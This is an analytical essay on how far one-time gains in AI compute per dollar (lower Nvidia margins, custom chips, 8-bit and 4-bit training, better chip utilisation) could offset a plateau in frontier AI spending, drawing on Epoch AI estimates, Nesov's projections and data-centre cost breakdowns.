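# One-time gains in AI compute per dollar and how far they could offset a spending plateau

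## What happens to AI compute when spending stops rising?

Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they perform. The compute behind the most capable models has grown several-fold a year for more than a decade, partly because chips improved but mostly because the leading developers paid for far more hardware each year. Spending cannot multiply like this indefinitely, and once it stays flat, compute can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper. By most estimates, a dollar buys 1.3 to 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before, while training compute has recently grown about five times a year. A few changes in how the industry prices, designs and uses its chips could temporarily speed up the gains in compute per dollar, and the severity of the slowdown depends partly on how much improvement those changes can still provide.

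### Compute and what it costs

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, a floating-point operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. Training a model consists almost entirely of these operations, so their total number measures the size of the job. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, or FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, the processor behind the largest models of 2024, is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Real work never reaches the rated speed. A hundred thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of it for three and a half months perform between 3 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

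A job of that size was a frontier training run in 2024, the computation that produces one of the most capable models of its day. In accounting terms, the cost of such a run includes only the part of the hardware's value that it uses up, because the same chips go on to other work. On that basis, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. For models such as GPT-4, the largest expenses were AI chips and staff. Other server components made up 15 to 22 per cent of the cost, the network between machines 9 to 13 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

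Compute per dollar, or price-performance, is how much computation a dollar of hardware or data-centre spending buys, adjusted for inflation. It depends on both engineering and pricing. A seller's gross margin is the share of a product's price that remains after the direct cost of making it, so a chip that costs $400 to make and sells for $1,000 has a gross margin of 60 per cent. If the price of that same chip fell to its production cost, a buyer would get two and a half times as much compute for the same money.

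These quantities fit together in a simple identity. The compute in a training run equals the dollars spent on it times the compute each dollar buys, and the growth rates multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

The research group Epoch AI gives a figure for each term of the identity in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. The product of 3.5 and 1.49 is 5.2, which is closer to 5 than the data give reason to expect, because the chip figure covers only purchases since 2023, when Epoch AI finds that the gains came in spurts. Epoch counts longer training runs as a separate source of growth,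 but the identity includes them in spending, because a run that occupies its chips for longer uses up more of their value.

Spending grew 3.5 times a year and compute per dollar grew 1.49 times. Because these factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes to the growth in compute. The natural logarithms are 1.25 and 0.40, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. Epoch AI also found that spending was the main contributor in a longer series, in which training compute rose 4.4 times a year from 2010, but it gave no exact share. In a spending plateau, when the largest developers' yearly spending on computing stops rising, the spending factor falls to 1. Compute then grows 1.49 times a year instead of 5.2 times, or 1.3 to 1.4 times if chips return to their long-run rate of improvement.

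### Nesov's calculation of 2025

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, works out what a spending plateau would mean over decades. It compares the largest training systems at two-year intervals, counting the cost of the whole installation, including the chips.

| Year | Training system | Peak FLOP/s (BF16) | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
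| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, on trend | – | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of these systems rises about 160-fold, or by a factor of 3.55 a year. Between 2024 and 2026, their cost rises by a factor of 2.35 a year. Over the same two years, the price of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s falls from about $45,000 to $22,000, so price-performance improves by a factor of 1.42 a year, close to the 1.39 that Epoch AI estimated at the time. Nesov considered a $140 billion system in 2028 borderline plausible. The next step on the same path would cost $770 billion in 2030, and Nesov thought nobody would pay for it unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

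If funding stops growing after the 2028 system, training compute will grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year. From 2022 to 2028, it would have grown by a factor of about 2,000. Another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take between 22 and 23 years (ln(2,000)/ln(1.4)), until about 2050.

The date assumes that AI earns too little to justify larger systems, that price-performance keeps its historical pace for two more decades, and that the largest budget stays exactly flat. Nesov relaxed the last assumption in the comments under the essay. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If spending rose similarly after 2028, it would grow by a factor of roughly 1.1 a year. With price-performance improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, compute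 would grow by a factor of about 1.55 a year, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045.

One commenter had estimated nearly the same rate from the supply side, by multiplying growth in world production of AI chips (1.3 times a year) by growth in performance per unit of chip area (1.2 times a year). Nesov doubted that world chip supply much affects a single company's budget, so the agreement may be partly coincidental. Even 1.55 times a year is far below the 3.55 times of the preceding years. Nesov forecast "wailing and gnashing of teeth in the early 2030s", followed by faster growth from a lower base.

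### How spending has moved since

Spending has so far risen steeply. Nesov took $80 billion as a large company's yearly capital expenditure, or capex (money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers). Amazon alone now spends nearly that much in a quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts its capex for the third quarter of 2026 at $78.7 billion. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion that quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, and puts the 2026 total at up to $828 billion. Some of that money goes into warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but AI is driving the increase.

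The developers' own compute spending has grown even faster. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling.

The size of individual sites gives a rougher check on Nesov's table. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has an estimated capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, that is 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, somewhat above Nesov's entry for 2026. The 2028 entry looks harder to reach, because Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about a quarter of what the trend requires. A developer could, however, join several sites for one run. Nesov came to a similar view in *Since the end of (very weak)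 training scaling laws*, which has 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028 instead of the 5 gigawatts implied by the earlier trend. The largest single systems may therefore fall below the old trend while total spending is still rising.

It is unclear whether total spending will level off soon. Amazon has said it will spend meaningfully more in 2027, and Google has said its capex will increase significantly. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars that year. In the analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending rises from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays nearly flat at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Forecasts that far ahead deserve limited weight, because the four companies' guidance for 2026 alone rose by at least $80 billion between January and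 October.

The companies are also running short of their own cash. In the third quarter, four of the five in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all but Microsoft, spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. Lenders have filled the gap so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing systems and data centres for Anthropic, which had announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. But two of Anthropic's suppliers, Broadcom and Google, had promised to absorb part of any losses on most of that debt, so the case is weaker evidence of what lenders would do without such guarantees.

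A plateau in the industry's capex would not immediately affect frontier developers, partly because they can grow for some years by taking over capacity that now serves others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80 per cent of the total within five years. Epoch calculates that continuing to quadruple their compute after that would require capex to more than double each year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which it considers feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

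The other reason is that each year's spending adds to a stock of chips that companies already own. Suppose capex has been growing 1.7 times a year and compute per dollar 1.4 times, and capex then freezes. Companies keep buying chips with the same yearly budget, and each batch is more powerful than the one before. Ignoring retirements, the stock still grows about 1.8 times in the first flat year, 1.6 times in the second and 1.5 times in the fourth, and its growth gradually settles at 1.4 times a year. The identity therefore gives the eventual growth rate, and growth in available compute takes a few years to fall that far.

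### What a one-time gain is worth

Some improvements raise compute per dollar by a certain factor and are then exhausted, so they change its level but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose a dollar buys 100 units of compute today, and that amount grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. The dollar will buy 140 units after one year, 196 after two, 274 after three and 384 after four. If a one-time doubling also arrives in the second year, the figures become 140, 392, 549 and 768. Compute per dollar is then twice what it would have been from the second year on, but from the third year it again grows by a factor of only 1.4 each year.

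A gain of this kind is equivalent to a jump forward in time, and the length of the jump follows from asking how long ordinary progress would take to deliver the same factor. If G is the gain and r the long-run rate, the answer is the t for which rᵗ = G:

years of progress = ln(G) / ln(r)

A one-time doubling of compute per dollar equals 2.1 years of growth if compute per dollar otherwise grows 1.4 times a year, and 2.6 years if it grows 1.3 times, because a slower trend takes longer to produce the same gain. Independent gains multiply, so their equivalents in years add.

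In practice, a gain arrives gradually, as companies replace old machines and renegotiate prices. If it is spread evenly over T years, it raises the yearly growth factor from r to r × G^(1/T) for those years. For example, a doubling over three years multiplies the growth factor by 1.26, raising it from 1.4 to about 1.76. It returns to 1.4 in the fourth year. The table applies both formulas to several sizes of gain.

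| One-time gain | Worth at 1.3× a year | Worth at 1.4× a year | Yearly growth if spread over three years, from 1.4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 1.60× |
| 2× | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.76× |
| 3× | 4.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.02× |
| 4× | 5.3 years | 4.1 years | 2.22× |

Even the last row falls well short of the growth that rising budgets have supplied. To keep compute growing at Nesov's 3.55 times a year through three years of flat spending, one-time gains would have to multiply compute per dollar by about 16 on top of the normal trend, and by about 16 again over the next three years.

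The timing of a gain also matters, as Nesov argued to commenters who expected falling chip margins to soften the slowdown. A developer with a fixed budget would buy more chips if they became cheaper. If the price falls before the plateau, the extra compute therefore arrives in years when compute is already growing fast. This leaves less of the gain for the years that follow and makes the drop in growth between the two periods sharper.

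Several one-time changes could raise compute per dollar. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, could accept a lower gross margin. Large buyers could turn to custom chips that they design or commission, such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Developers could train in 8-bit or 4-bit number formats instead of 16-bit, which lets a chip perform more operations per second. They could also leave fewer chips idle and get the others to do useful work at closer to their specified speed. Each of these gains is limited, since Nvidia can't give up more than its whole margin and chips can't be busy more than all of the time. The gains also overlap, since a custom chip is cheap partly because its owner avoids paying Nvidia's margin. Nesov was wary of the label "one-time", arguing that the long-run trend in price-performance is probably made up of such gains, which different people notice at different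 times.

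## Does the long-run trend already include these gains?

Nesov's doubt about the label "one-time" affects the arithmetic, because a doubling from cheaper chips adds to a trend of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year only if the trend does not already include it. Whether it does depends on which prices, number formats and chips researchers used to measure the trend. The main estimates differ on all three and range from 30 to 49 per cent a year.

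### How researchers measured the trend

The low end of the usual range comes from Epoch AI's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), which estimated the rate for leading data-centre hardware. Epoch AI calculated each chip's price by dividing the price of a DGX, Nvidia's eight-chip server, at the chip's release by eight, so the result includes the chip's share of the server and of the links between chips. It adjusted these prices for inflation using a producer price index for the data industry. A later version raised the estimate to 37 per cent a year, with a range of 30 to 45 per cent.

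These estimates compare chips in a fixed number format, so they exclude gains from a chip's ability to calculate in fewer bits. In a companion piece, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman (2024) found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips had grown by 36 per cent a year, and that better number formats and tensor cores (circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one step) had provided further gains. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses Epoch's data for an even stricter comparison. It measures chips in 32-bit arithmetic, although modern training mostly uses faster formats, and counts only the purchase price, in 2024 dollars.

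In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) independently estimated the trend using data on 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released from 2007 to 2025, though they could not find prices for about a third of them. They found that performance per dollar grew by 41 per cent a year in 16-bit arithmetic and 31 per cent in 32-bit, compared with the 30 per cent they list for Epoch in both formats. They attribute the differences partly to Epoch's wider mix of chips and partly to how it handles tensor cores, which Epoch treats separately and they count as part of the chip's normal progress.

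Another reason for the higher 16-bit rate is that Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016. Del Sozzo and colleagues entered the older chips at their 32-bit speed, so the 41 per cent includes the one-time gain from moving from 32 to 16 bits. This is a small case of the double counting that worries Nesov.

Epoch's newest estimate, the 49 per cent a year in its dashboard, uses another method. Epoch AI calculated how much performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, across 24 chips:

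performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Both sums cover all the chips sold in the quarter. TPP measures speed, adjusted for number format. Chips that buyers spend more on have more influence on the result. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia's GB300 accounted for 53 per cent of spending and had 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100. The average for all chips was almost the same, at 2.32, although a few custom chips had far higher figures.

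The prices cover only the chip or module, not the server. Nvidia chips are priced at what buyers paid, including Nvidia's margin, while Google's and Amazon's chips are priced at what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners. Epoch converted all prices to 2025 dollars using the consumer price index. An exponential fit gave growth of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

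| Estimate | Yearly growth | Chips | Prices | Number format | Inflation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 30%, later 37% | Leading data-centre chips | Server price divided by eight | Fixed | Producer prices, data industry |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | 41% (16-bit), 31% (32-bit) | Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | Launch price of the chip | Fixed, with 32-bit speeds standing in before 2016 | None |
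| Epoch AI, 2026 | 49% | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Chip or module; production partners' price for custom chips | Any, through TPP | Consumer prices |

Part of the spread comes from inflation. Epoch's 49 per cent would be 45 per cent without the inflation adjustment. If inflation had run at the same pace throughout the longer period, Del Sozzo and colleagues' 41 per cent would be about 45 per cent in constant dollars.

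### Total Processing Performance

TPP stands for Total Processing Performance, a measure that the US government uses to restrict exports of AI chips. As CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains, the rules of October 2023 made it one of three criteria for identifying controlled chips. The calculation is short:

TPP = peak operations per second × bits per number

Speed is measured in trillions of operations per second. One threshold in the rules is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If a chip supports several formats, the highest TPP counts. The rules don't count speedups from sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip part of the work when half of the numbers are zero.

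On most chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so switching to a shorter format doesn't raise TPP. Huang's law, Nvidia's preferred account of its own progress, does include these gains. In the version that Del Sozzo and colleagues describe, speed rose about 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on the P100 in 2016 to 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, with sparsity, on the B200 in 2024. The same two chips have TPP scores of 304 and 40,000, a 132-fold increase. The remaining factor of eight comes from a fourfold cut in bits and a doubling from sparsity.

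A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training therefore gets a gain that Epoch's trend doesn't include. This holds as long as speed rises exactly in proportion to the cut in bits, which is not the case for one widely sold chip.

### The GB300 exception

In Epoch's data, the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, delivers 32 per cent more performance per dollar than the GB200, from the earlier Blackwell generation. Nvidia's specifications show where the increase comes from. The table gives each chip's speed without sparsity, in thousands of trillions of operations per second, and the resulting TPP.

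| Format | GB200 speed | GB200 TPP | GB300 speed | GB300 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 2.5 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 5 | 40,000 | 5 | 40,000 |
| FP4 (4 bits) | 10 | 40,000 | 15 | 60,000 |

The FP8 and FP4 speeds come from Nvidia's comparison of the two generations. Its data sheets for full 72-chip racks match that comparison, listing the GB300 rack with the same BF16 and FP8 ratings as the GB200 rack and 1.5 times its FP4 speed. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* also attributes the improvement to FP4 and memory.

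Epoch does not list the number format behind each score, but it puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100's performance. A TPP of 60,000 is 197 times the P100's 304, while 40,000 would be only 132 times, so the GB300's score is based on FP4. Its TPP is 50 per cent higher than the GB200's, but its performance per dollar is only 32 per cent higher, which implies a price about 13 per cent higher. For a developer training in BF16 or FP8, the GB300 offers about 12 per cent less peak speed per dollar than the GB200. TPP does not capture the GB300's other improvements, which include 50 per cent more memory and about twice the speed on one step of language-model computation.

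Nvidia made FP4 faster partly by cutting back other capabilities. The GB200 rack performs 2,880 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and the GB300 rack only 100 trillion. Scientific computing needs that precision, but AI does not. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that chip area freed this way can go to tensor cores, citing the GB300's Blackwell Ultra design as their example. Little 64-bit hardware is left to trade after a cut of more than 95 per cent.

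Scoring the GB300 at its 8-bit speed and refitting Epoch's quarterly data lowers the overall trend from 49 to about 40 per cent a year. For the Nvidia chips that Epoch lists separately, the same correction lowers the trend from 48 to 36 per cent. Much of the difference between the new estimate and the older ones therefore comes from the number format used to score the GB300.

### Is 49 per cent a new rate?

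The remaining growth was also uneven. According to Epoch, performance per dollar improved by only 6 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. On average, chips bought in 2024 delivered 23 per cent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91 per cent more than those bought in 2024.

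This pattern follows from how buyers replace hardware. Blackwell chips made up 20 per cent of tracked spending in the last quarter of 2024, 60 per cent two quarters later and 79 per cent at the end of 2025. Average compute per dollar improves quickly while a new generation's share is rising, then stops improving once nearly everyone buys that generation, until the next one arrives. In the final quarter of 2025, the average rose by less than 3 per cent, against about 16 per cent in the quarter before.

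Epoch's series covers twelve quarters and includes only one such change of generation in full. It begins on the flat stretch before the change and ends after most of the jump. Comparing successive chips over a longer period is less sensitive to timing. In early 2023, the H100 gave 27 per cent more performance per dollar than the A100, which Nvidia had released in 2020. The GB200 gave 91 per cent more than the H100 in late 2024, and the GB300 another 32 per cent in 2025. Together with a cut in the H100's price between the first two comparisons, these steps make a 3.4-fold gain over five years. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter in that time, so the gain in constant dollars was about 4.3-fold, or 34 per cent a year, even with the GB300 scored on FP4.

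Measuring from 2016 raises the rate again. Epoch finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, an improvement of 49 per cent a year over nine years. If the gain since 2020 was 4.3-fold, the gain in the four years before that must have been eight- or ninefold. Nvidia introduced tensor cores in those years, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that tensor cores and the earlier 16-bit hardware together raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

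So 49 per cent a year looks more like a one-time gain measured while it was under way than a new long-run rate. The evidence is not decisive, because the longer comparisons rest on the prices of a few chips and Epoch has not yet extended the series into 2026. Still, the lower end of Epoch's interval, 36 per cent, falls within the range of the older estimate, and 1.3 to 1.4 times a year remains the better guide to growth in compute per dollar after a plateau begins. The choice of rate affects how much later gains are worth, because a doubling equals 2.1 years of progress at 1.4 times a year but only 1.7 years at 1.49.

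### Nesov's objection

The tensor core also shows why Nesov distrusts the distinction between a trend and the one-time gains added to it. Introducing tensor cores was a one-time gain, but it accounts for a large part of what now looks like steady progress. If other parts of the trend also came from one-time gains, thinner margins or 4-bit training might help sustain the growth in compute per dollar of 1.4 times a year rather than add to it.

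Nvidia's own account supports this view of the past. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) breaks down a 1,000-fold rise over ten years in how fast a single Nvidia chip runs AI models. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, complex instructions such as those for tensor cores 12.5, and better manufacturing only 2.5, which leaves a factor of two for sparsity. On a logarithmic scale, manufacturing accounts for 13 per cent of the total. An updated version in slides from the US National Academies reaches about 5,000-fold over 12 years by adding another halving of the bits per number, slightly better manufacturing and a doubling of the chip's area.

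These figures measure speed, not speed per dollar, and a chip with twice the area also costs more to make. But they show how little of the progress came from a source that renews itself. Measuring in TPP would cancel only the fourfold cut from 32 to 8 bits and the doubling from sparsity, leaving a 125-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, complex instructions account for about half of that increase and better manufacturing for about a fifth. The rest comes from number formats, whose 16-fold gain exceeds the fourfold cut in bits. In Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, makes the same point about design work, saying that each new processor needs "fresh ingredients", whereas engineers once relied on ever smaller transistors.

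Part of the objection concerns measurement: has a particular gain already raised the historical rate? The answer differs from gain to gain.

| Gain | Is it in the measured trend? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner Nvidia margin | Outside | The estimates use Nvidia's selling prices, which still include the margin |
| Custom chips | Partly in the 2026 estimate | Epoch counts Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay for them |
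| 8-bit training | Outside | Estimates in a fixed format ignore it, and TPP cancels it |
| 4-bit training | Partly in the 2026 estimate | TPP cancels most of it, but counts the GB300's extra 50 per cent |
| Less idle or wasted capacity | Outside | The estimates use peak speed, whatever share of it buyers put to work |

A cut in profit margins would enter the trend only when it happened, and so far the trend includes only a small one. Epoch assumes that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raises the chip's performance per dollar by 15 per cent before inflation. Custom chips have raised average performance per dollar more than they have raised its growth rate. When only the separately listed Nvidia chips are counted, growth in Epoch's data is 48 per cent a year instead of 49, so a shift towards custom chips cannot explain the recent acceleration.

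The measures also miss improvements in how well chips work together. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's index for this capacity includes memory and communication between chips, which peak speed leaves out. The result concerns running models, not training them, but it shows that useful output can grow much faster than peak performance.

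The rest of the objection is about forecasting, so measurement cannot settle it. The future trend may depend on a gain even if that gain lies wholly outside the past trend. One commenter under *Slowdown After 2028* forecast growth of 1.4 times a year through 2045. The commenter assumed that operations per unit of chip area would grow 1.25 times a year and that manufacturing would become about 5 per cent cheaper each year, which together give 1.31 times. The rest came from a fourfold gain as Nvidia's margin falls, worth about 7 per cent a year over two decades. Anyone who adopted that forecast and then added a margin cut would count the cut twice.

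Nesov replied that nobody can reconstruct the trend from specific causes so far ahead. The parts of a data centre outside the chips might keep getting cheaper even if chips stalled, for example, and past forecasters also struggled to name the next source of progress while progress continued. On that view, 1.4 is extrapolated from history and already allows for improvements nobody has identified. A baseline nearer 1.3 is therefore safer for a calculation that adds the identifiable gains separately, unless there is reason to expect other improvements to make up the difference.

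## How much cheaper would AI data centres be if Nvidia's margin shrank?

For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 93 per cent of it from data centres, and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent. The products it sold therefore cost about $29 billion to make. A lower margin would raise compute per dollar beyond its historical trend, but the cost of a data centre would fall by a much smaller percentage than the price of Nvidia's chips, because more than half the cost of a typical data centre goes to other things.

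Nvidia's margin has barely moved so far. It was 73.4 per cent a year earlier and 75.0 per cent in the previous quarter. Nvidia expects 71 to 72 per cent for the quarter to January 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

That fall in Nvidia's margin may not lower prices for buyers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year. If the margin falls from 74.8 to 71.5 per cent while prices stay the same, each product has become 13 per cent more expensive to make. Compute per dollar improves only when Nvidia charges less for a product that costs the same to make.

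### What a B200 costs to make

The gap between cost and price is widest for the chip itself. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia's main Blackwell chip costs around $6,400 to make. It sells for a reported $30,000 to $40,000.

| Part of the B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
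| Losses from failed packages | $1,000 |
| Two logic dies | $900 |
| Power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing | about $500 |
| Total | about $6,400 |

The logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, account for less than 15 per cent of the cost. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked beside the dies so that data can reach them quickly. Packaging joins the dies and memory stacks into one unit. If a finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside it are lost too.

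Nvidia and its suppliers don't publish most of these prices, so Epoch AI based its estimate on analysts' reports, teardowns and the accounts of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the dies. It gave each uncertain quantity a range, drew values from the ranges at random many times and added up the cost each time. For the dies, it assumed that a wafer costs $17,000 and that 40 to 70 per cent of the dies on it work, most likely 60 per cent. A wafer has room for about 65 dies of this size. If 60 per cent work, that gives 39 usable dies at about $436 each, or roughly $870 for the pair.

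Each chip's 192 gigabytes of memory cost $14 to $17 per gigabyte. The packaging cost is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch started from TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, estimated how much of it came from Nvidia, and divided that by the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips it expected Nvidia to ship. It also assumed that 65 to 95 per cent of packages pass their tests, which puts the loss from failures at $420 to $1,700 per chip.

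At the reported prices, a production cost of $6,400 implies a gross margin of 79 to 84 per cent on the chip. Errors in the cost estimate hardly change this, because the cost is a small share of the price. For a B200 that sells for $35,000, raising the production cost from $6,400 to $8,000 would lower the margin from 82 to 77 per cent. With memory prices rising, the higher cost may be more accurate today.

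Nvidia's overall margin was about 73 per cent when Epoch made the estimate. Epoch explains that this is lower than the margin on the chip because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside larger products, such as server boards and rack trays, and probably earns a lower margin on the other components. For example, if a chip that costs Nvidia $6,400 and sells for $32,000 comes with parts that cost $5,000 and sell for $10,000, the margin is 80 per cent on the chip, 50 per cent on the parts and 73 per cent on the two together. The company-wide figure is therefore better for estimating the margin on everything a data centre buys from Nvidia.

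### From chip prices to data-centre costs

A product that costs c to make and carries a gross margin of m sells for c/(1 − m). If the margin falls to m′ and the production cost stays the same, the new price is (1 − m)/(1 − m′) times the old one. Cutting the margin from 75 to 50 per cent therefore halves the price, and cutting it from 75 per cent to zero reduces the price to a quarter of its original level.

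Only Nvidia's part of the bill shrinks in this way. If a share s of a data centre's cost goes to Nvidia and everything else costs what it did before, then

new cost ÷ old cost = 1 − s × [1 − (1 − m)/(1 − m′)]

The gain in compute per dollar is one divided by the result.

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they draw, so s is usually calculated per gigawatt of capacity. In the comments under *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov used figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, including buildings and infrastructure. Of that, $34 billion is computing equipment, which includes $22 billion of Nvidia content. On these numbers s is 22/50, or 44 per cent.

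If Nvidia's margin fell from 75 to 50 per cent, its share of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre would fall from $22 billion to $11 billion, and the total from $50 billion to $39 billion. The same money would then buy 1.28 times as much compute. That equals 0.7 years of ordinary progress if compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, or 0.9 years if it grows by a factor of 1.3. With no margin at all, Nvidia's products would cost a quarter as much, $5.5 billion, but the data centre would still cost $33.5 billion. The same money would buy 1.49 times as much compute, equal to 1.2 to 1.5 years of progress.

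The gain is larger if the calculation leaves out the building. Nvidia's share of the computing equipment is 22/34, or 65 per cent, which gives a gain of 1.48 times at a 50 per cent margin and 1.94 times at zero. This seems the right measure for a company that already owns its sites and only needs to replace the machines in them. Nesov expects such replacement to become more common once growth slows, because buildings, power and cooling last longer than chips.

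But a full site can't take more chips when they get cheaper. Suppose a developer has $34 billion to replace the equipment in a one-gigawatt site, and Nvidia's prices halve. The replacement now costs $23 billion, which leaves $11 billion for expansion. Each additional gigawatt costs $39 billion, including the building, power supply and chips, so the $11 billion pays for 0.28 gigawatts. The developer ends up with 1.28 times the original capacity, the same gain as if it had built everything from scratch. If it spends the same budget at each later replacement, its capacity rises to about 1.40 times the original in the second round and approaches 1.48 times only after several more. With four or five years between replacements, most of the gain beyond 1.28 times would come too late to help in the first years of a plateau, though a site with spare power would get there sooner.

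### Other estimates of Nvidia's share

The main alternative to these figures is from the broker Bernstein, which put the cost of a gigawatt at $35 billion, below the $50–60 billion that Nvidia had given (*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, 2025). That works out at $5.9 million for each rack of 72 GB200 chips, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure.

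Nvidia's processors account for 39 per cent of the total cost and networking for about 13 per cent. Close to a third goes to mechanical and electrical systems, including about 6 per cent for generators and turbines. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a similar figure, 7 per cent, for power generation. Storage and the general-purpose processors that run alongside the AI chips cost little by comparison.

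Bernstein's breakdown agrees well with Epoch's work on the B200. If 39 per cent of a $5.9 million rack pays for 72 chips, each chip costs about $32,000, which is within the range of reported prices. At that cost per rack, $35 billion buys racks containing about 427,000 chips, whose memory would cost $1.2 billion at Epoch's prices. Bernstein estimates that memory makers receive roughly $1–1.2 billion per gigawatt.

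Bernstein calculated that Nvidia's gross profit alone makes up about 29 per cent of data-centre spending, assuming a margin of about 70 per cent. Dividing 29 by 70 puts Nvidia's total share of spending at 41 per cent, close to SemiAnalysis's 44 per cent, even though the two firms disagree by $15 billion on the cost of a gigawatt. Bernstein also found that the same budget would buy nearly 19 per cent more racks if chip margins were about 50 per cent, and the formula gives 20 per cent. The article mistakenly describes this as a 19 per cent saving as well, but getting 19 per cent more racks for the same money means that each costs 16 per cent less.

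Most of the remaining difference from the 1.28 above comes from the starting margin. With Bernstein's cost shares, a fall to 50 per cent from 75 per cent, instead of from 70, would give 1.26 times as much compute per dollar.

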